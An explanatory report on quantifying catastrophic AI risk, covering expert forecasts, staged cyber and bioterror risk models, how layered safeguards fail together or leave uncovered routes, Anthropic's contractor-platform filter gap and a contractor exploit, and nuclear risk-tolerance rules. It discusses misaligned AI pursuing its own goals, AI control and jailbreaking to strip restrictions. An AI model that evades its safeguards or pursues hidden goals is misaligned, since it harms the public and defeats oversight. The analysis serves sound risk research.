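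An expert quoted by Saeri and colleagues said environmental harm persists because large models and data centres will keep consuming energy. Another panellist blamed politics, saying that the environmental risk was already severe without AI and that nobody seemed likely to tackle it. PPC Land cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' electricity use will more than double by 2030. It also cites a 2026 study that found the land surface around a data centre warms by about 2°C on average after the centre starts operating.

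This evidence shows real damage, but nothing close to the "continental-scale devastation" that the scale requires for environmental harm. The damage could qualify much more easily on financial grounds. If each tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage (estimates vary widely), AI would cause $100 billion of damage over five years by adding 100 million tonnes a year, about 0.25% of global emissions. But most of that damage would come after 2030, so it counts only if an expert assigns it to the year of the emissions. One panellist expected only minor or moderate harm from companies that manage their energy use well.

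For inequality and unemployment, the quoted expert reasons that inequality is already built into economies. AI could take jobs in some sectors while making the owners of AI systems rich. As in the panellist's example of a million software engineers, lost wages alone could reach $100 billion even if AI displaced only a tiny fraction of the world's workers. If the experts had all counted lost wages this way, their figure would surely have been far above 11%. Most must have either had something worse in mind, such as an economic collapse, or subtracted other people's gains.

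There is little evidence on how AI has affected jobs. The economist David Autor, interviewed in Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, said that nobody really knows how many jobs AI has eliminated, because the whole labour market is slowing. Employment growth among young people is down in every sector, with or without a degree, so a fall in any one occupation is hard to attribute to AI. Job counts may also miss the first effects. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), these may appear in the market value of human expertise, so workers could keep their jobs but earn much less for their skills.

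Power centralisation is the clearest case of a self-reinforcing risk. An expert quoted by Saeri and colleagues called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are best placed to profit from it and can use those profits to stay ahead. The route to catastrophe is mainly political, through authoritarian lock-in or a total surveillance state. One panellist imagined the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that used it to watch its citizens. Financial losses alone seem less likely to be catastrophic. An expert who expected dominant firms to squeeze out new AI laboratories put the resulting losses between $100 million and $10 billion, one level below catastrophic.

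As evidence of centralisation, a panellist noted that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 share index, most of them now AI companies, make up 38% of its value. The panellist said that their share had roughly quadrupled in five years and that, if the trend continued, the other companies would make up only a quarter of the index by 2030. That projection doesn't quite fit the figures, because a fourfold rise to 38% implies a start at 9.5%, and a linear trend from there would leave the other companies with a third rather than a quarter. The panellist also conceded that the rise might be a bubble. In any case, share prices are weak evidence about political power, since a company can be worth trillions in a country where courts and elections still work.

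Saeri and colleagues find a stronger argument in *Gradual disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), which argues that ordinary people have influence largely because economies and states need their work and consent. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI replaces people in enough of these roles, they can no longer gain influence by threatening to withdraw, even if nobody sets out to seize power. It is much less clear whether this could happen by 2030 than whether it could happen at all.

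### What safeguards on a model can reach

Saeri and colleagues treat dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and misalignment as risks in which an AI model directly enables the harm. A developer can address these risks by training the model to pursue the intended goals, preventing theft of the model's weights, or filtering requests and answers. Since one model can enable several kinds of harm, one good safeguard can reduce several risks. Saeri and colleagues think users and the businesses that deploy AI would usually act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst outcomes.

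Inequality and power centralisation arise from who owns AI and who profits from it. Even a perfectly safe model could put a million people out of work, and might do so faster if employers trusted it more. Environmental harm depends on how much computing people buy and how power companies generate electricity. A more efficient model reduces that harm only if growing demand doesn't cancel the savings. For problems like these, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests competition policy, labour protections and governance changes alongside technical measures.

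The panel's numbers only partly fit this division. The three model-level risks each fell by 43% to 47%. Environmental harm and power centralisation fell by less, as one would expect if the experts were mostly thinking of safeguards on models. But competitive dynamics fell the most, even though it depends on markets and politics as much as any risk on the list.

PPC Land attributes all five persistent risks to markets, distribution and geopolitics. Saeri and colleagues come close to the same view when they say that the experts gave structural reasons for much of the persistence, but they also class two of the five risks as model-level. These claims are easier to reconcile if safeguards can reduce some of the danger in each category but not the rest.

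"Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, covers both a lone criminal using a commercial chatbot and a government building autonomous weapons. The chatbot's developer can refuse the criminal's requests and close the account. It can't do that to a government that trains its own models, or to a criminal who downloads a model and strips out its safeguards. Pragmatic mitigations would presumably deal with more of the commercial misuse, so most of the remaining risk would be outside any one company's control. Similarly, the MIT AI Risk Initiative points out that if one country restricts AI with dangerous capabilities, everyone may still be at risk from countries that don't.

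A low risk figure after mitigation can therefore depend on who adopts the measures. If only the most careful developers adopted them, the model-level risks might fall by much less than the panel expected, because attackers could switch to a less careful developer's model.

### Why the race seems to fade

Saeri and colleagues blame competition for much of the remaining danger. A developer that holds back a risky model bears the whole loss, while everyone benefits, including its rivals, so each developer has a reason to do too little. It is odd, then, that the panel expected the catastrophic risk from competition itself to fall from 16.6% to 7%.

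The most likely explanation is that experts were told to assume that organisations and governments make an effort to address AI risks. Racing is dangerous largely because it discourages such efforts, so an expert who accepts the assumption is already imagining less intense competition. The 7% is the chance of catastrophe if the effort happens, and nobody asked the panel how likely that is. Competition could be the main reason business as usual continues, and still add little danger if the effort were made.

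Some panellists also thought that racing would be fairly easy to restrain. One suggested that AI developers set up a mutual insurance company, which they would own jointly and use to police one another and set minimum standards. Developers would have a selfish reason to join, since an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would turn the public and regulators against all of them. The same panellist was less confident that competition between countries could be restrained. Another panellist expected AI companies to release products they privately believed were dangerous, as car and chemical companies have done.

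Experts may also have counted the damage from racing under the other risks it contributes to. This would help explain why the final figure is low, but not why it fell so far, because counting this way should have lowered the starting figure too.

The panel's estimates are some evidence against the view that racing drives most of the remaining risk. If all the danger from AI capabilities came from racing, mitigations should have cut it by the same 58%, from 21.5% to about 9%, but the panel put it at 12%. The comparison is rough, because 120 people claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and only 68 in competitive dynamics, but it suggests that the experts saw other causes. In their written reasons, they mentioned several, including abilities that nobody predicted and models that spread beyond anyone's control.

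### Why misalignment ends below environmental harm

After mitigation, the figure is 9% for AI systems pursuing their own goals and 12% for data centres and their emissions, but this gap may not be real. With only 34 environmental experts, chance could easily produce a three-point difference. The two groups also rated their own fields, and if environmental specialists are more pessimistic in general, their figure would be higher for that reason alone.

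Misalignment, unlike environmental harm, overlaps with another category, which lowers its figure further. The study's definition of "dangerous capabilities" includes mass harm by misaligned systems, so an expert who feared an AI system launching cyberattacks on its own initiative could have counted that risk there instead.

The experts could also name measures against misalignment that might work within five years. The expert who gave slower AI progress much of the credit also expected that "AI control" (methods to limit what a model can do even if it has bad goals) and tests for hidden scheming might prevent a catastrophe before AI systems began to improve themselves. This expert also counted on rules forcing companies to adopt basic internal security. Another expected many narrow systems, each causing limited economic damage, instead of one superintelligence that is either safe or disastrous.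 Cutting emissions, by contrast, means replacing power stations and persuading governments that have resisted for decades.

Misalignment could still deserve more attention than environmental harm, because the catastrophic level has no upper limit. A $100 billion loss and human extinction both count as catastrophic.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical catastrophe from either environmental harm or misalignment costs $200 billion, but that one misalignment catastrophe in fifty also kills a million people. At $10 million per death, that rare case costs about $10 trillion, which raises the average cost of a misalignment catastrophe to about $400 billion. With a 12% probability, environmental harm has an expected loss of $24 billion. Misalignment has a probability of only 9%, but its expected loss is $36 billion, which is 50% higher. The gap would be far larger if even a few of those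 rare disasters killed more than a million people.

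## Working out how much a mitigation lowers the risk

The Delphi experts expected pragmatic measures to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, but they didn't have to name the measures that would do it. Risk analysts can also reach such a figure by breaking the path to harm into stages, estimating each one separately and multiplying the estimates. Under this method, a mitigation reduces the risk only if it lowers the estimate for at least one stage.

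The share of experts who think a mitigation works doesn't show how much it lowers the risk. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, between 51% and 84% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would effectively reduce that risk. Those experts could all be right even if filtering removed only a twentieth of the danger. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure and that companies would carry it out well, under competent regulators.

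### Attackers, attempts, success and damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built staged models of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if the attacker gets through every step. Murray and colleagues asked how likely each step was *given that the previous one had worked*. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a fifth of attackers could manage any one of them. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But the attackers who manage the first step are the skilled ones, so perhaps 60% of them also manage the second, and 70% of those manage the third. The chance of success is then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 8.4%, which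 is about ten times as high.

The researchers first estimated a baseline from the years before attackers made much use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Finally, a simulation repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

Estimating how much a mitigation lowers the risk takes a lot of work. A single ransomware scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 experts approached took part. For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five experts. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

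With the AI models of October 2025, seven of the nine scenarios came out riskier than the baseline, but that count is out of date because newer models have long overtaken those. In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected damage appeared to fall. This was partly because the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. If an attack usually costs $1 million but has a one-in-ten chance of costing $50 million, the average is $5.9 million. A narrower range that leaves out the rare case lowers the estimate to $1 million, which makes it look as if AI had made the attacks less harmful.

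These risk models describe unmitigated risk. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because determined attackers could still *jailbreak* the best AI models, tricking them into ignoring their restrictions. They suggest that later versions of the risk models include the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI.

That factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds. If a type of attack causes $100 million in losses a year without AI and $180 million with it, and safeguards let only a quarter of attackers get full access, the added $80 million falls to $20 million, for a total of $120 million. Applying the factor to the whole $180 million would give $45 million, which wrongly assumes that AI safeguards also prevent attacks that don't use AI.

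Murray and colleagues also left out anything that defenders might do in response, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### Six numbers for a biological attack

Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research non-profit, built a simpler model of one narrow danger, that an individual or a very small group starts an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses six parameters and three types of people: those with a PhD in laboratory biology, science graduates, and everyone else who might be relevant. The right-hand column below gives example measures that would act on each parameter. Righetti's own figures assume no further mitigations.

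| Parameter | Without AI help | With AI help | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of each type | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same | Nothing practical |
| Share who could make a virus | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% | Safeguards on AI models |
| Share whom someone would catch or stop | Varies by type | Same | Policing, screening of DNA orders |
| Number per million who would try in a year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 | Deterrence |
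| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | Same | Faster detection of outbreaks |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Same | Vaccines and treatments |

Righetti estimates that AI help on this scale would raise the chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are science graduates and others who are much less likely to try than biologists. Counting only how many people are capable would therefore overstate the increase in risk.

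The layout can also be used to compare very different measures. Safeguards on AI models can remove only the 0.85 percentage points that AI adds, so even perfect ones would leave a risk of 0.15% a year. Detecting outbreaks early enough to halve the chance of an epidemic would reduce the entire risk, including the part that doesn't involve AI, to 0.5%. Perfect safeguards and early detection together would leave less than 0.08%.

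These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the AI-assisted risk runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, and the lower end is no higher than the central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was 0.6%, with a range from 0.1% to 3.3%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same kind of model to cyber and biological risks, and concludes that the biological evidence is too thin to support a numerical floor. A staged model is still useful then, because people who disagree about the total risk can find out whether they disagree about skill, intent or how epidemics behave.

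### How a chain of unlikely steps can mislead

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a shorter chain to estimate the risk from biological weapons far more dangerous than any that exist. The blogger Zvi (2026) goes through the estimate in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic gave each capable group a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt, and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success. It put the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. It treats a total of 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate and cites others as low as 1 in 20,000.

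For a single group, multiplying the three highest figures gives 1 in 500, and multiplying the three lowest gives 1 in 200,000. Both ends of the total range are therefore consistent with about ten such groups. The high end is 400 times the low end, although no stage varies by more than a factor of ten.

Zvi distrusts arguments that multiply the probabilities of unlikely events, and thinks several of these numbers are too low. States have tried to build such weapons before, and more would presumably try if AI made success likely, so the first two stages are not independent. If half of the ten groups made an attempt, the high estimate would rise from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 10 per decade. A stage that looks unlikely by itself can be likely once the earlier stages have happened, as with the skilled hackers.

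### What forecasters expect safeguards to achieve

Few studies have asked for the same biological risk with and without specific safeguards. One is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which came out in July 2025. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert gave three answers:

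| Situation | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

AI adds 0.95 percentage points, and the safeguards take away 0.85 of them. That is 89%, or about nine-tenths of the added risk. As a share of the *total* risk, the cut is only 68%, because the safeguards leave most of the original 0.3% in place. Both percentages are correct, so a claim that safeguards remove "most of the risk" should say which risk it means. In the terms of this subject, the residual risk is 0.4% a year and the marginal risk is 0.1 points. (The sums use medians of separate answers, so the typical expert may not have had exactly this reduction in mind.)

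The 0.4% depends on an ambitious package of measures. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a short memo on the study, the experts had to imagine that:

- frontier models had to have closed weights, so that nobody outside the company could download them;
- developers had put safeguards against jailbreaking in place;
- major economies legally required companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

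The closed-weights condition does not hold in late 2026, because developers still publish the weights of capable models. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, and no company can recall a model once users have downloaded it.

Screening is only partly in place. Righetti counts it among the defences an attacker faces today, but the forecast assumed that every major economy would require it by law. In 2025, Britain had voluntary guidance, and the United States had tied its rules to federal research funding. Even if one country had a strict law, an attacker could order from another. Better screening laws alone also wouldn't make 0.4% an estimate of the present risk, because the closed-weights condition is already unmet.

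A rough calculation shows how much losing half of the package might matter. If the measures on AI models and the screening of orders are equally effective and work independently, each must let through about a third of the added risk for the two together to let through a ninth. If open-weight models made the AI measures useless, screening alone would leave a risk of 0.3% plus a third of 0.95%, or about 0.6% a year. That is about 50% higher than the risk with both measures, and about half the 1.25% risk with neither.

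### Testing one stage in a laboratory

One practical advantage of a staged estimate over an overall guess is that researchers can measure individual stages. For example, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks related to rebuilding a virus. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

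In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and superforecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists' predictions were the furthest off, at 30% without AI and 40% with it.

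The trial was small. Those percentages work out at about five people out of 76 and four out of 77, a difference of one person. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with AI making novices nearly three times as likely to succeed, or only a fifth as likely. It is evidence against the large uplift that the virologists had in mind for models of that period, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

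After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. A fivefold rise in skill would then only about double the original 0.3%, as one would expect if about a third of that risk depended on novices' skill. The question also covered accidental releases from laboratories, which don't depend on novices' skill.

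Forecasters had made the opposite mistake about written tests. In the July 2025 study, most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Knowledge and hands-on skill are different stages, and AI seems to have got through the first much sooner than the second.

This is also a problem for the 0.4% figure. The median expert in the July study said the yearly risk would be 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. AI passed it, yet the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed later gave only 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Differences between the two panels could explain part of the gap. But people's answers about a hypothetical future may also be a poor guide to what they will believe when it arrives, and the estimate of what safeguards would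 achieve is based on such answers.

### Layers that fail together

Companies usually rely on several safeguards, expecting one to catch what another misses. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and their misses are independent, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, of those requests get past both. A third such safeguard lowers this to 0.1%.

Misses by different safeguards are often related. The same disguise may get a request past both a system and the filter guarding it if both are built on the same language model. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause defeats several protective layers at once.

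Suppose each layer misses 10% of requests, and a tenth of those misses come from a cause that all the layers share. This shared cause lets 1% of requests through, however many layers there are. Each layer misses another 9% of requests independently of the others, so two layers let through another 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.81%. The total is about 1.8%, compared with 1% if all the misses were independent. A third layer cuts the independent part to 0.07%, but the shared cause keeps the total at about 1.1%.

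| Share of misses with a common cause | Two layers let through | Three layers let through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |

The third layer was supposed to cut the risk by 90%. If the layers share a tenth of their misses, it cuts the risk by about 40%, and if they share half, it cuts the risk by almost nothing. In the latter case, a company would do better to find the cause of the shared misses than to add a fourth layer.

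Assuming that layers fail independently when they don't understates the risk by a larger factor when the layers are better. Two layers that each miss 1% of requests would let through 1 in 10,000 if they were independent, but almost 11 in 10,000 if a tenth of their misses share a cause. The risk is then understated by a factor of almost 11, compared with 1.8 for the weaker layers.

### Routes that a safeguard doesn't cover

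A safeguard can also work well and still be absent from some of the ways in. If it stops 95% of attempts on the routes it covers, and 80% of attempts come by those routes, the share that gets through is:

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.04 + 0.20 = 24%

Five-sixths of the 24% total comes from routes the safeguard doesn't cover. Making the safeguard perfect on the routes it covers would only reduce the total to 20%, while extending it unchanged to every route would reduce it to 5%. A second layer with the same gap would hardly help, since a route that both layers miss acts like a common cause of failure.

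The 24% figure also holds only if attackers don't look for the gap. If half of the attackers on covered routes switched to an uncovered one, 60% of attempts would meet no safeguard, and 62% of all attempts would get through. The safeguard would still stop 95% of attempts on the covered routes, so a company that tested it only there would notice no change.

### Eleven months with the filters off

Anthropic runs *classifiers*, automated filters meant to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access without these filters, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it.

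The cause was a single software flag, meant only for internal use. The blocking and the logging were nominally separate layers, one to prevent misuse and one to detect it, but the flag switched off both, so the system never passed suspicious conversations to anyone for review. Outside vendors handled a third layer, the vetting of contractors, and many of them could not have screened out even the less capable attackers whom Anthropic worries about.

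It was also a failure of coverage. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was still open, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

The 50,000 contractors were presumably a small fraction of Claude's users, but the risk depends more on what share of attackers might take that route. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. If one attacker in ten had done so, a classifier that stopped 95% of attempts elsewhere would have let through 14.5% of all attempts instead of 5%.

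Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from *red-teaming* (exercises in which people try to make a model misbehave), and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62 of these and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

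The review is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teamers. It found no problems in the 30 red-team transcripts it checked out of 378, but at 95% confidence, as many as 34 of the 378 could still have been a problem. An attacker would have had the best cover as a red-teamer, because the job was to ask for dangerous things, and Anthropic named red-teaming as a role an attacker could have taken. The short conversations are also less reassuring than they seem. Zvi argues that an attacker may be stuck at only one or two points, in which case a single exchange could make a real difference.

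None of this suggests that anyone misused the access. Few people want to build such weapons, so a safeguard can be off for a long time without anything happening. A year without incident is therefore poor evidence that a safeguard is working. Anthropic concluded from the discovery that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### How each error shows itself

A wrong estimate for one stage is the easiest error to find, because someone can run a trial and compare the result with the forecast, as Active Site did. The estimate also goes out of date. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic retrained a classifier to block far fewer harmless biology questions than it had at the model's launch. Anthropic checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful ones. But the miss rate measured at launch was for the old classifier,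 so a risk model that still includes it has the wrong number. Running the same set of test attacks after every change would show how the miss rate had changed.

Testers can detect a common cause of failure by counting the attacks that beat both layers. If two layers each miss 100 out of 1,000 test attacks and fail independently, about 10 attacks should beat both. Testers who found 18 would have good reason to suspect a shared cause, since chance alone would produce that many only about one time in 70. Testers need to send every attack to both layers, because in normal use the first layer to block an attempt ends it, and nobody learns whether the second would have missed it. Outsiders can seldom do this count themselves because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

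Gaps in coverage are the hardest problems for a developer to find on its own, because it tests a safeguard where the safeguard is running. A gap can show up as an absence of alarms where there should be many. Red-teamers on Anthropic's contractor platforms were deliberately sending harmful requests, so a working classifier should have recorded many alarms there. A count of alarms by platform would have shown none for eleven months. Otherwise, developers tend to learn about gaps from outside. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

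## How nuclear regulators decide that a remaining risk is tolerable

Anyone judging an estimated remaining risk needs a limit to compare it with. Nuclear engineers and officials took about twenty years to agree on theirs. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a limit on how often a reactor accident might happen, which depended on how much radioactive iodine the accident would release. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounted their history in August 2025, when the goals were still unchanged.

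Regulators used to ask whether a plant had sound barriers and generous safety margins. They didn't quantify the risk they were accepting, and they had no method for doing so until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

### Starr's two limits

Chauncey Starr, the engineer who wanted society rather than experts to decide how much risk to accept, is associated with the question "how safe is safe enough?" In 1981 he answered it with an upper limit on risk and a lower target for designers. The limit was a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, which he thought was about the risk people accept in routine life. The target was about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards.

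The wide gap between the lower figure and the upper limit allowed for mistakes. If designers aimed for the lower figure and their calculations were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the plant would still be well below the limit.

The NRC and Khlaaf and Myers West both reproduce the lower target as "10^-8 (0.1 deaths/yr/million)", but the two figures don't match, because 0.1 deaths per million is 10^-7. Starr probably meant 1 in 100 million, because natural disasters kill roughly one or two Americans in a million each year, and a hundredth of that is close to 10^-8.

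Starr also expected companies to do much to prevent meltdowns out of self-interest, because a company whose reactor core melts loses the reactor. Companies gain much less from a containment building or a remote site, which protect the public rather than the plant, so he wanted the regulator to require those. He also wanted it to check that companies were looking after their own interests competently.

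### A thousandth of the risk people already face

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 made the question urgent. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drafted the first trial goals in 1980. Some of its figures came from comparing nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and preferably fewer than two.

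The commission chose a different comparison. Its 1986 policy has two numerical objectives, each set at 0.1% of a risk that Americans already face:

- For people within a mile of a plant, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

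Industry guidance for new reactors expresses these limits as 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year. Each limit is a thousandth of the ordinary risk, which implies an ordinary yearly risk of about 5 in 10,000 for fatal accidents and 2 in 1,000 for fatal cancer. If 10,000 people lived within a mile of a plant exactly at the first limit, accidents there would kill one of them every 200 years on average.

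The commission chose 0.1% by judgment, not from a theory. It considered the figure low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, and added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. This is a reasonable way to protect neighbours, but it doesn't limit the size of a disaster, because both objectives concern an average person's risk and are the same whether a plant has a hundred neighbours or a hundred thousand. The policy also includes a goal for society as a whole, without a number, that nuclear power should be no more dangerous than competing ways to generate electricity.

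The policy also has no limit on contaminated land. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the advisory committee supported exploring broader changes to how the rules treat economic damage, but the commission decided only to update its guidance on costs and benefits. The 1983 draft of the goals left out sabotage because there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases".

### Stopping the calculation earlier

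To calculate how many people an accident would kill, an analyst has to predict the weather, the evacuation and the health effects of radiation. It is easier to stop at an earlier point in the accident. NRC staff therefore use two working targets:

| Event | Target frequency per reactor |
|---|---|
| Core damage | Less than 1 in 10,000 years |
| Large early release of radioactive material | Less than 1 in 100,000 years |

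A release is "early" if it happens before people nearby can evacuate. If such a release would kill about one in twenty people within a mile, the release target matches the first health objective, because a twentieth of 1 in 100,000 is 5 in 10 million.

Regulators struggled to find a workable substitute for their health objectives. The 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but didn't define the term, and staff spent years trying to. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. A technical definition would then have changed the policy without a deliberate decision to do so, and the commission let staff stop work on it.

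The working targets are not legal limits. A reactor whose calculated risk of core damage is above 1 in 10,000 a year can keep running, but the NRC expects its operator to propose only changes that reduce the risk or leave it the same. In 1990 the commission considered the calculations too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and said that staff should use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were good enough.

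### Britain's three regions

Britain's scheme grew out of a public inquiry in the 1980s into a proposed reactor at Sizewell. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear sites, later extended it to other industries. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions:

| Region | Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | What the operator has to do |
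|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, or stop |
| Tolerable if ALARP | From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Follow current standards and good practice |

The upper limit for the public is the same as Starr's. The limit for workers is higher, at 1 in 1,000, partly because the public, unlike workers, has the risk imposed on it.

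According to HSE, the upper limits "rarely bite", since most industries do much better and public concern often decides the matter first. Gas in the home killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, which is inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks, which left their tenants with an unfair share of the risk even though the average was low.

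HSE also describes its figures as guidelines to apply with common sense. Many companies use the figures to set their own targets. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a conference paper by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises the results of this practice.

### What a company has to spend

Most of the effort goes into the middle region, where the operator must satisfy the ALARP rule. The legal test comes from a 1949 court case about a miner's death. The court compared the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and held that an employer could refuse to act only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. As HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, a company may therefore have to adopt a safety measure even if it costs more than the harm it prevents.

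HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example. A chemical plant will run for another 25 years, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. The benefit of removing this risk is the number of casualties, multiplied by the value of preventing each one, the yearly chance and the number of years:

| Casualties | Value of preventing each (2003 prices) | Expected benefit over 25 years |
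|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| 40 permanent injuries | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| 100 serious injuries | £20,500 | £512 |
| 200 slight injuries | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | £9,283 |

An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify spending up to £9,283. HSE multiplies this by a "disproportion factor", which grows with the danger. Using a factor of 10, it concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000. A measure that removed only half of the risk would justify about half that amount.

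The limit is only £93,000 for preventing an explosion that kills 20 people because the explosion is very unlikely. If its true chance were 1 in 10,000 a year, the same calculation would give £930,000. The estimated probability therefore matters as much as the value placed on a life, and it is usually much less certain. HSE warns that inputs can be wrong by a factor of three or more. An error that large could raise the limit above £150,000, so a company that rejects a £150,000 measure because its limit is £93,000 hasn't made a convincing case.

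The calculation also has limited legal force. A company can't use it to justify a risk in the unacceptable region, or to avoid good practice unless its alternative works at least as well. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites, doesn't consider whether the company can afford a safety measure. In ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the test is what more the operator could do and why it shouldn't do it. Inspectors usually judge this by looking at established good practice. There may be little of that for a new technology, so the operator has to argue the case in much more detail.

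The flexibility of ALARP is also its main weakness, because no formula fixes the disproportion factor and two competent inspectors could disagree about the same measure. Under a fixed limit, however, an operator who meets the limit has no reason to adopt even a very cheap improvement. The American system is closer to a fixed limit. To require an existing plant to go beyond adequate protection, the NRC must generally show that the change would make the public substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost. In Britain, an operator who wants to reject a measure has to show that its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

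### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk treats a thousand separate deaths the same as one accident that kills a thousand people, but most societies find the single accident worse. Regulators therefore also use a *societal-risk line*, which limits how often accidents may kill N or more people. The larger N is, the lower the permitted frequency.

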